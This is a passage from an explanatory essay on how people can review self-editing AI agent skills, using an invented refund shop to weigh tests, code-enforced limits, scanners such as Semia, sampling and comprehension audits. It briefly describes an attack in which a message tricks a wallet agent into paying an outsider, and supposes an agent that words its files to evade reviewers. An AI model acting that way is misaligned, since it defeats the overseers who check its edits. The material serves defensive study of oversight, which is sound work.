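A long block of advice is hard to test because nobody can tell which sentence caused a result. ACE's playbooks address this with separate entries and a count of how often each one helped. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) turns each skill into a contract with four parts: its purpose, the procedure, a checklist of behaviour that a program can test, and version numbers.

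The checklist, or rubric, sets out when the skill applies and what the agent should then do. Each criterion has a weight. After an attempt, the system computes

*q* = weight of the criteria met ÷ weight of all the criteria that apply

The attempt passes the rubric if *q* is at least 0.7 and the agent has broken no hard (compulsory) criterion. The system then compares this verdict with whether the task succeeded. The contract may be too loose if the attempt passes but the task fails, and too strict if the reverse happens.

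Take the refund skill's second rule, on damaged goods. Suppose its contract gives a full refund a weight of 3 and a photo a weight of 1. A customer with a broken vase and no camera gets a full refund without a photo. Then

*q* = 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75

and the attempt passes. If the photo is a hard criterion, the attempt fails. When staff later confirm that the refund was right, the system has a case against the contract, and a language model proposes a revision, perhaps to accept a written description.

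Before the revision takes effect, a program compares the old and new rubrics on stored past attempts. Compared with the old rubric, the new one must not disagree with the outcomes more often or reject a larger share of the successes, and it must do at least as well when successes and failures count equally. A revision that changes a hard criterion must improve on at least one of these measures. It must also leave the skill's basic purpose unchanged.

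Ma and colleagues tested Skill-V on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Skill-V completed 95.3% of the chores with about 200 stored entries, while Skill1, a rival system, completed 97.5% with 5,000, the most its library could hold. On WebShop, Skill-V led by 85.9% to 82.9%. If each entry had 100 words, a person could read 200 of them in 84 minutes but would need 35 hours for 5,000, though entries in the two libraries may differ in size.

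The test on past attempts also left fewer revisions to review. The system adopted 10 revisions with the test and 46 without it. It also did worse without the test, succeeding on only 75.0% of the chores, but Ma and colleagues give a single figure for each version, so chance may explain part of the gap.

Itemised contracts can help with several premises. The rubric compares the text with what the agent does, which is relevant to premise 2. A reviewer can look up the cases that led to a revision, which helps with premise 4. Someone can also use the version history to undo one revision without changing the others, which helps with premise 5. Ma and colleagues didn't test any of this on human readers.

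Like SELM, Skill-V doesn't protect the shop from a bad measure of success. Star ratings would give it no grounds for revising rule 4, but later objections from the accounts department would.

The library also contains only part of what the agent learned, because Skill-V trains the model's weights at the same time. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, completed 14.8% of the chores before training. After training it completed 78.6% without any skills and 95.3% with the library. Someone who read all 200 entries would therefore learn little about the larger gain, which came from training the weights.

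### Deleting and merging

Skill-V adds and revises skills but doesn't delete them, whereas SELM does. Hu and colleagues capped SELM at 30 active skills. It moves the skills it retires to a "graveyard" and can't reuse their names.

Deletion seems to improve performance as well as save readers time. With Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of spreadsheet tasks, the full system scored 56.5%, compared with 50.4% without the graveyard and 42.5% without the test that a revised library must pass before adoption. But the graveyard blocks names, so the same bad advice could return under a different name. If the manager deletes rule 4, the agent may learn it again from the next five-star review by a loyal customer. To prevent this, the shop would need a list of rejected rules with the reasons, and a check that compares meanings as well as names.

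Merging replaces several similar rules with one. Warp, a company that makes tools for programmers, did this with Buzz, an agent that drafts replies to people who mention the company online. According to Warp's *Agents Need Feedback Loops, Not Perfect Prompts*, Buzz began with a long checklist, which made its replies robotic and failed in new situations. The team replaced the checklist with principles such as "Be helpful, not defensive". The file became smaller and, in the team's view, the replies improved, though Warp gives no figures.

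This kind of shortening can weaken premise 3. A manager who reads "Be generous to loyal customers" can't predict what the agent will do on day 45, whereas rule 4 makes that clear. Anthropic gives nearly the opposite advice for context files, recommending instructions concrete enough to verify. Its guide to skills recommends giving the model freedom where many approaches would work and exact instructions where mistakes would be serious. The shop could use a principle for the tone of its replies and keep an exact figure for when a refund needs staff.

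### Warp's review before adoption

Warp also has people review what its agents learn before it takes effect. Its founder, Zach Lloyd, gives an example in *How to build a self-improvement loop for your Skills*. An agent sorts incoming requests about a piece of software and labels one "ready to implement". Lloyd changes the label to "needs info" and explains in a comment that the request doesn't settle whether the new feature needs a setting. Once a day, another agent collects such corrections and proposes an edit to the sorting skill. The edit takes effect once merged.

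Warp's *Build a self-improving agent* suggests having the agent propose edits weekly. The agent may edit only a project-specific file, so it can't alter the skill that other projects share. Reviewers should check whether the new principle generalises correctly, whether the edit stays within the permitted file, and whether it improves the agent's reasoning or only patches one case. None of these checks directly covers whether the correction that prompted the edit was right.

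This process partly repairs premise 5, because a bad edit has no effect if the reviewer rejects it. It can also help with premise 4, because Buzz's pull requests show the feedback, the principle drawn from it and the exact diff, which gives the reviewer some of the evidence. In the kettle case, this would have worked if the member of staff had typed "recalled model". But Warp considers it enough for its team to respond to Buzz with a single emoji showing what they did. At the shop, an emoji for "refunded" would recreate the record that misled the agent.

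An agent that proposes instruction changes weekly may repeat a mistake for a week before it proposes a fix, and then for as long as the pull request stays open. Warp doesn't report how much this delay reduces performance.

The fullest account of the process is Anthropic's May 2026 webinar, *How Warp builds self improving agents on Claude*. Anthropic sells the models Warp used, and Warp sells the platform it runs these agents on, so both have a commercial interest in the story. Neither the webinar nor Warp's own articles report how many proposed edits reviewers reject, how many faulty ones they approve, or how long a review takes. There is also no comparison with agents whose edits nobody reviews. Asked by an audience member how to measure progress, Lloyd said that Warp tracks figures such as the time taken to merge a change, but that for now people judge progress by looking at them.

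Lloyd was also asked about misleading feedback, for instance from a junior programmer. Lloyd suggested collecting more feedback and having the agent double-check, and pointed out that a person still decides whether to change the skill. The process therefore depends heavily on that person's attention, but most of the instruction changes that Yang, He and Zhou studied received no substantive review.

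### Three reasonable edits that are wrong together

A manager could review every edit carefully and still end up with a bad skill. Suppose the manager has deleted rule 4, and the agent then proposes three additions over three months:

> March: If the customer can't take a photo, accept a written description of the damage.
>
> April: Don't ask customers to send back damaged items that cost less than $50.
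>
> May: Refund each item in an order separately.

Each has a good reason behind it. The customer with the broken vase had no camera. Posting a broken $15 mug back to the shop would have cost more than the mug. Someone waited two weeks for a $20 refund because another item in the same order was lost in the post. The manager approves all three.

In June, a customer who bought ten lamps at $45 each writes that they all arrived broken. The agent accepts the description, doesn't ask for the lamps back, and issues ten refunds of $45. Under Rule 3, only refunds above $200 go to staff, so nobody at the shop sees the case. If the customer was lying, they got ten working lamps for free.

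The loss would not have happened without all three edits. Without the March edit, the customer would have needed photos, and without the April edit, they would have had to return the lamps. Without the May edit, the $450 refund request would have gone to staff. When the manager approved each of the first two edits, another safeguard was still in place. The May edit removed the last one, but its diff contains nothing about photos, returns or the $200 limit.

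The risk grows with the number of edits. Suppose each approved edit has a 2% chance of combining badly with something already in the file. After 50 edits, the chance of at least one bad combination is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

An agent that proposes one edit every working day would reach that point in ten weeks. The 2% is invented, and the true chance probably rises as the file gets longer, because each new rule can combine with more old ones.

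In the webinar, someone asked Lloyd how to stop skills from growing and keep them consistent with each other. Lloyd said that a skill file shouldn't be very big, and that the agent proposing edits can be told to keep the files tidy and look across all the skills before choosing where to put a change. This may reduce contradictions and repetition, but the three refund edits don't contradict or repeat each other.

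### Whole-file reviews, expiry dates and recorded reasons

A better response is to schedule reviews of the whole file, in which someone reads all the rules together as if they were new. The reviewer should also test the rules on made-up customers, including dishonest ones, since the scenario method worked better than other ways of reading in Porter and Votta's experiments. This might take 15 minutes for the refund skill. Reading the made-up library of 200 skills every quarter would take about 38 hours a year, not counting time for thought. Because edits tend to come in bursts, the shop could also review a skill after every tenth edit instead of waiting for the scheduled date.

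Expiry dates make someone reconsider each rule separately. If the April edit lapsed after six months unless the manager renewed it, the manager would have to look at it again with the May edit in place. Anthropic advises against putting time-sensitive instructions in a skill because they become wrong without anyone noticing, so the shop should keep the dates in a separate record and have a program remove expired rules from the skill. Only rules that grant something should expire, because if rule 3 lapsed by accident, large refunds would go out without staff approval. Even so, the agent may perform worse when a useful rule lapses, and a busy manager may renew everything without reading it.

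The shop can also record a reason for each rule, including any safeguard the rule relies on. The note for the April edit might be "Postage costs more than the item. Staff still see refunds above $200." Anyone who proposes to split refunds could search the notes for "$200" and find that another rule depends on the limit. In CLAUDE.md files, people can put the notes in comments, which Claude Code removes before loading the text, so they take up none of the agent's context. Claude still sees the comments if it opens the file to edit it, and they make the file longer for human readers.

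Neither Anthropic nor Warp reports a test of these three practices, so the case for them rests on examples like the one about the lamps. A recorded reason can also be as wrong as the rule it explains, as with the note about a loyal customer that the agent might attach to rule 4.

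## Tests, enforced rules and sampled audits

The shop can also reduce how much anyone has to read. It can run the agent to see what an edit changes, enforce some limits in code, have a program search the skills for known dangers, read a random sample of files, or test whether the people who approve edits understand them. These methods can catch faults that a careful reader would overlook, but most of them could still miss rule 4.

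### Running the agent with and without an edit

A behavioural test compares what the agent does before and after a change. The shop writes a fixed set of made-up requests and runs the agent on them with the old skill and then with the new one. If the model and everything else stay the same, any difference larger than chance would explain comes from the edit.

Suppose that in one request, a customer of three years asks for a refund on day 45. The agent refuses with the old skill and pays with the new one. The manager only has to look at the outcomes that changed, rather than predict the effect of rule 4 from its wording, and this outcome might prompt them to ask where the new policy came from. The test also directly addresses premise 2, because it measures behaviour instead of inferring it from the text.

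Agents don't always act the same way twice, so testing an edit with a single run can mislead. If the edit changes the outcome in half of all runs, one run has a 50% chance of not showing the change, but the chance that none of five runs shows it is only about 3% (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03).

*SkillGen* (2026) describes a system that automates such tests. It generates candidate skills, tries each on tasks set aside for the purpose, and returns the one with the largest net effect. But a net effect can hide harm. A skill that fixes six tasks and breaks two has a net effect of four, even if the two broken tasks are the most important ones. The manager should therefore see which outcomes changed as well as the total.

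The main weakness of behavioural tests is that they miss cases nobody included. The lamp fraud needed several damaged items from one order, no photos, and a total above $200. Suppose one request in 500 is like this, and the shop builds its test from 100 past requests picked at random. The chance that none of them is of this kind is

0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

The shop would need about 1,500 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one. Inventing awkward customers is more efficient, but somebody has to think of them, and a person who could imagine the ten lamps might have spotted the problem in the text without a test.

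### How much of a skill a test exercises

An agent can pass a test without needing most of the skill's rules. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) measured how often this happens. A language model rewrote each skill's instructions in the form "When this condition holds, the agent shall do this", and people corrected the results. For each run, another model judged whether the condition had come up and, if so, whether the agent had followed the rule.

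By this standard, a test covers rule 3 only if it includes a refund above $200. A hundred requests about $60 kettles would provide no evidence about rule 3, however well the agent handled them.

Tan and colleagues applied the method to SkillsBench, using runs from five combinations of model and agent program. On average, the runs covered 38.66% to 45.51% of the rules, so the benchmark left more than half untested. The judging model agreed with people about 89% of the time on whether a run covered a rule, which makes the figures approximate.

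The method can also help the shop find out why a task failed. If the agent broke a rule, the rule itself may be fine. Tan and colleagues took failed tasks, emphasised the instructions that the agents had broken, and gave the agents three more attempts. The agents then succeeded on 16.0% of the failed tasks on average, though some might have succeeded on another attempt without the emphasis.

Testing every rule wouldn't be enough, even if none were false like rule 4. If the shop had written one test for each of the March, April and May edits, it would have covered all three without testing a case where all three apply to the same customer.

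Using a model to judge the runs adds uncertainty, because the model can reach the same verdict for different reasons each time. In *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), models repeatedly judged whether the output of two human-resources applications followed their instructions. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. But for rules that involved counting words, the most common justification appeared in as few as 19% of runs, because the models kept giving different counts.

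Shergadwala left conditional rules out of the experiment. If a rule requires a photo of damaged goods and the agent didn't ask for one, a judge seeing only the agent's reply can't tell whether the agent disobeyed or the goods were undamaged. All four refund rules are conditional, so the shop's judge would also need the order records. Shergadwala recommends that code check everything it can and that models judge only questions of meaning.

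### Moving rules from prose into code

Code can also prevent the agent from breaking a rule. In *Formal Skill*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose moving a skill's procedure out of prose and into the system that runs the agent. The model receives a short, structured description of each action it may request. Python programs carry out the actions, and the system keeps a record of the task's progress. Hooks, small programs that run automatically at fixed points, use that record to determine what the model may do next.

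One of their skills repairs faulty code in phases. At first, the model can see only a tool for collecting evidence, so it can't change anything before it has looked at the failure. It then gets a tool for editing the code, and a hook rejects any edit to a protected file. The system then runs checks and returns the task to the editing phase if they fail. Once they pass, the model can write its report, but another hook prevents it from finishing until the required files exist. In an ordinary SKILL.md, each of these limits would be a written instruction that the model might not follow.

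The shop could do the same with parts of its refund rules.

| Rule | What code can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Returns within 30 days | The number of days since delivery | Whether the item is unused |
| 2. Damaged items | Whether the customer attached a photo | Whether the photo shows the damage described |
| 3. Refunds above $200 | The total refunded and whether staff approved it | Whether staff should approve it |
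| 4. Late refunds for regular customers | How long the customer has shopped there | Whether the shop should have this rule |

If rule 3 had been enforced in code, the ten-lamp fraud would have reached a member of staff. The refund program would have added up everything refunded on the order and stopped at $200, even though the May edit split the refund into ten payments. A programmer would have had to decide whether the limit applies to each payment or to the whole order, which would also have settled the question about the three $90 lamps that the manager and the agent answered differently. The limit is secure only if the agent can't edit the code or issue refunds some other way.

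Zhang, Gao and colleagues would keep some prose, since the model still has to interpret the task and choose among the permitted actions. They also concede that prose skills are easier for non-programmers to write, and suggest that a model could convert an existing SKILL.md into code. Somebody would then have to check the conversion. Code would also apply a false rule more consistently than a model does, so if rule 4 were converted, every regular customer who asked late would get a refund.

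The researchers compared their system, FairyClaw, with five other agent programs on 75 tasks. It scored highest with GPT-5.4, but only by 0.746 to 0.744, and came fourth with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used about 48% fewer tokens per task than the average of the others. The results suggest that moving procedures into code needn't make an agent perform worse. But the study compared whole agent programs, not the same skill in prose and in code, so it doesn't measure how many rule violations the hooks prevented.

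### Searching skills for missing safeguards

A program can search a skill for dangers without running the agent. Ordinary security scanners look for harmful code, but a skill's only safeguard may be an English sentence. *Semia* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill that controls a digital wallet. The skill requires a person's approval for payments to outside wallets but sends payments to other agents immediately. An attacker could send a message asking the agent to pay $500 to "my agent account", and the agent might do it.

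The program, Semia, first has a language model translate the skill into simple facts, for example that an action signs a payment, that an outside message can trigger it, or that a person must approve it. Ordinary code then checks that the facts fit together. It also turns them back into English and measures how much of the original skill they cover, since a model can easily leave out the one sentence that contains a safeguard. If either check fails, the model tries again.

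Once a translation passes, eleven fixed rules search the facts. The most important one reports any high-risk action without a human approval step. The model takes no part in this search, so the same facts always give the same findings, and each finding comes with the facts that led to it.

Semia found 97.7% of the risky skills in a test, and 84.5% of the skills it flagged were risky. The test used 541 skills, mostly from the marketplace for the OpenClaw family of agents. Two of the researchers had labelled the skills without seeing Semia's output, using the same eleven kinds of risk that Semia checks for. They judged 301 skills to be risky, and 278 of those lacked a human approval step. The 97.7% therefore mainly measures how well Semia detects a missing approval step, as defined by the people who built the tool.

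A tool that flagged every skill would find 100% of the risky ones, and 55.6% of its warnings would be right. Its F1, a score that combines those two figures, would be 71.5%. Semia scored 90.6%, while the same language model reading the skills directly scored 70.7%. So the translation and fixed rules helped, and the model alone did no better than flagging every skill.

Semia also found 17 exploitable weaknesses in published skills, which the marketplace's maintainers confirmed. Neither of the two existing scanners in the comparison had flagged any of those skills. Most of Semia's false alarms were about minor actions, such as adding a calendar event, that the researchers thought didn't need approval.

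Semia wouldn't flag rule 4, because its checks don't test whether a policy is true. It might also miss the deletion of rule 3, because its check for missing approval covers running programs, running generated code, signing transactions and writing to a blockchain, but not ordinary refunds. Wen, Li and colleagues also leave open whether an agent obeys an approval step in its skill. To enforce that step, the shop would need code like the $200 limit.

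Whatever tool the shop uses should examine the whole folder. In one test reported in *Structured Security Auditing and Robustness Enhancement for Untrusted Agent Skills* (2026), an automated auditor recognised none of the malicious skills when it read only SKILL.md, but two-thirds of them when it also read the scripts and reference files.

### Reading a random sample

Automated tools can't answer most of the questions in the right-hand column of the refund table, so people still have to read some of the text. If they can't read all of it, they can read a random sample of the files.

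Suppose a share *p* of the files in a library are faulty, and a reviewer who reads a faulty file notices the fault with probability *r*. For one randomly chosen file, the chance that it is faulty and the reviewer notices is *p* × *r*. The chance of finding nothing in that file is 1 − *pr*, and the chance of finding nothing in any of *n* files is (1 − *pr*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

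1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ

If 5% of the files are faulty and the reviewer never misses a fault, 59 files are enough for a 95% chance:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

A reviewer who notices only half of the faults needs 119 files:

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)¹¹⁹ ≈ 0.95

The table shows how many files a reviewer needs to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

| Share of files that are faulty | Reviewer notices every fault | Reviewer notices half | Reviewer notices a fifth |
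|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 149 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |

At three minutes each, reading 59 skills of median length would take about three hours, and reading 119 about six. The formula assumes that the library is much larger than the sample, so it overestimates the sample needed from a small library. In the made-up library of 200 skills, ten of them faulty, a perfect reviewer would need to read only 51.

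Nobody knows *r*. Porter and Votta's professional teams found between 15% and 43% of the known faults in a document, so assuming that reviewers notice half may be optimistic. The shop could estimate *r* by planting a few known faults in copies of the sampled files. Without the case records, *r* may be close to zero for a fault like rule 4, and then no realistic number of files would be enough.

Suppose the manager, who notices half of the faults, reads 119 files and finds nothing wrong. If 5% or more of the library were faulty, the manager would find a fault in at least 95% of such samples, so the true share is probably below 5%. This helps in judging the library as a whole, but if 4% of 200 skills are faulty, eight of them are still in use.

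The result also doesn't clear any single file. If 5% of the files are faulty, an unread one has a 5% chance of being faulty. If the manager has read a file and passed it, the chance is

*p*(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *pr*) = 0.025 ÷ 0.975 ≈ 0.026

or 2.6%. The refund skill could therefore be faulty whether or not it was in the sample. The shop should always read skills that control money, and sample the rest.

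Sampling is also poor at finding conflicts between files. If the manager reads a tenth of the library, the sample has only about a 1% chance of including both files in a given contradiction. Random sampling does help against a dishonest agent, because the agent can't know which files somebody will read, though it can still choose how to word them.

### A minimum level of understanding

The value of *r* depends partly on how well the reviewer understands the work. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that oversight becomes empty below a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person below it may still have the power to approve or stop the work, but couldn't figure out what had gone wrong or what to do about it. A reviewer can meet the threshold without being able to do the whole job by hand. For example, a programmer should be able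 to reason about how a program might fail, but needn't remember every detail of the language's syntax.

They also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. While everything goes well, the AI system makes up for what the person no longer understands, and nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens. A manager who has approved every edit for a year because the ratings were good might first notice it when the accounts department asks about the lamps. The idea is plausible, but it is based on earlier research on automation, and nobody has measured a threshold at which oversight collapses.

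A single threshold for everyone is unlikely. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that how much understanding is adequate depends on the person, the thing to understand and the purpose. For example, the shop's manager has to predict refunds but may never need to know how the code adds up payments, which the programmer who maintains the $200 limit has to know.

*(Im)Paired Programming* provides some experimental evidence that working with agents reduces understanding. The researchers randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the chatbot had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own program. Those with the agent had built a more accurate game in less time, but they did much worse on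 the questions.

The finding that students who accepted the agent's edits automatically understood less is based on small groups. Six students who sometimes did so averaged 61.5% on the questions, while seven who sometimes accepted edits file by file averaged 77.7%. The seven had also scored higher on a quiz beforehand, 71.4% to 60.3%. Even they did worse on average than the students with the chatbot. *(Im)Paired Programming* therefore suggests that approving each edit may not give people the understanding they would get from writing the text themselves. If this also applies to prose, the manager may understand the agent's rules less well than the three rules they wrote.

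Reviewing is also hard to combine with other work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that someone using an agent must pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking accuracy and foreseeing consequences.

European law has such a requirement but doesn't say how much understanding is enough. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capabilities and limitations, and can override or stop them. High-risk uses include hiring and credit decisions, so a shop's refund agent would probably fall outside the rule. The Act, passed in 2024, set a start date of August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date by up to 16 months for most of them.

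### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing people directly on whether they understand the work they are responsible for. The audit is designed for companies that develop the most advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the new code. Work stops if people can't explain what they approved.

Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They may choose at random or because a sign, such as a fall in review comments, suggests that people have stopped paying attention. The auditors study the work before telling anyone they have chosen it, then call in those responsible at short notice.

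The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and how it changed. The team may use software to find and display information, but not to produce answers. Somebody in the team must be able to answer on each important point, but no one has to know everything. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully do so.

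The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause development of that work and any release that depends on it until the team shows that it understands. After repeated failures, a whole department can lose its permission to release anything. The company may appeal. It shouldn't punish individuals for a poor result, because people who fear punishment have more reason to hide what they don't know.

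Bodkin et al. illustrate the method with an invented case. A team has built a program that ranks experiments, with agents writing about 70% of the code. Colleagues have reviewed every pull request, and the team leader explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens to an experiment that stops early, and the leader answers that the program leaves it out of the ranking. But when a colleague opens the code, they find that the program fills in the missing results with typical values, so an unfinished experiment could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

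An auditor could ask the shop's manager the same kind of question, such as what the agent does when ten $45 lamps arrive broken or how rule 3 applies after the May edit. The manager, who approved the three edits one at a time, might not know.

Rule 4 is a harder case. The manager could explain exactly which customers get late refunds and add, sincerely, that the shop wants to reward loyalty. Bodkin and colleagues want a clear measure of understanding, so they don't fail anyone for an error of judgement that the person can explain. An audit would catch rule 4 only if the auditor asked where the policy came from and checked the answer.

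Since nobody can audit everything, auditors take a sample. If teams would fail a quarter of the audits, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of at least one failure (the sampling formula with *r* = 1). If auditors recognise only half of the failures, they need 35 audits for the same chance of catching at least one.

### Review comments in AI research code

Bodkin and colleagues investigated whether people are paying less attention by analysing pull requests from 2,135 public repositories belonging to AI developers. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. By the last quarter, about 17% of pull requests showed detectable signs of AI use, and the true share is probably higher.

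| | Early 2024 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests without detected AI use that a person reviewed | Nearly 80% | About 80% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, no detected AI use | About 4.0 | Down to about 1.8 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, detected AI use | – | Down to about 1.4 |
| Pull requests from the busiest accounts that a person reviewed | About 50% | Below 30% at the lowest |

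People still reviewed most pull requests, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line of code. The last row covers 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. In repositories that were active throughout, the share of those accounts' pull requests that was reviewed fell less, to around 40%.

Fewer comments per line doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers did less work. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024. If the comment rate fell to 46% of its earlier level, the number of comments per contributor would have gone from 1 to

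2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3

This calculation is rough because the two figures describe different groups of people, but it suggests that reviewers may have written about as many comments as before and spread them over far more code. The line counts also include machine-generated files, which people have little reason to comment on. The data therefore support the concern that code volume is outgrowing human attention, but they don't measure how well anyone understood the code.

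### Objections to comprehension audits

The first objection is that audits take too much time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would occupy two auditors full-time for three months, or about 1,000 hours, and take another 150 hours of the company's time. That is roughly 52 hours per audit. An AI company could spare that time, but the shop couldn't do it for 200 skills. Instead, the shop could pick five recent edits a month and ask the manager to explain each one without notes or AI help, including which customers it affects. That would take about an hour, but it wouldn't be independent unless someone other than the manager ran it.

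People could also game the audits by cramming, rehearsing answers or secretly using AI. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, but a company that learns what auditors usually ask could train its staff to answer. Auditors may also have reason to be lenient if the company pays them or could withdraw their access. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that mandatory audits by outsiders the company can't choose would be the strongest protection.

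Some systems may contain too much for even a whole team to understand. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) treats this as normal and says people should state what they checked and assumed, keep the evidence, name who is responsible, list what remains unknown, make sure someone can intervene, and update all of this as the system changes. For the refund skill, the manager might write that they checked rules 1 to 3 against the written policy in March, found no source for rule 4, and can switch the skill off. This note would be more useful than an approval because the next reader would know where to look.

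Nobody has tried comprehension audits at an AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that the grading standards need work. A trial might not settle whether the audits are effective. If the auditors found few gaps, either the staff understood their work or the auditors asked the wrong questions, and the proposed trial couldn't show which. The trial could also audit volunteers who had never worked on the project, and if they passed too, the audit would be too easy.
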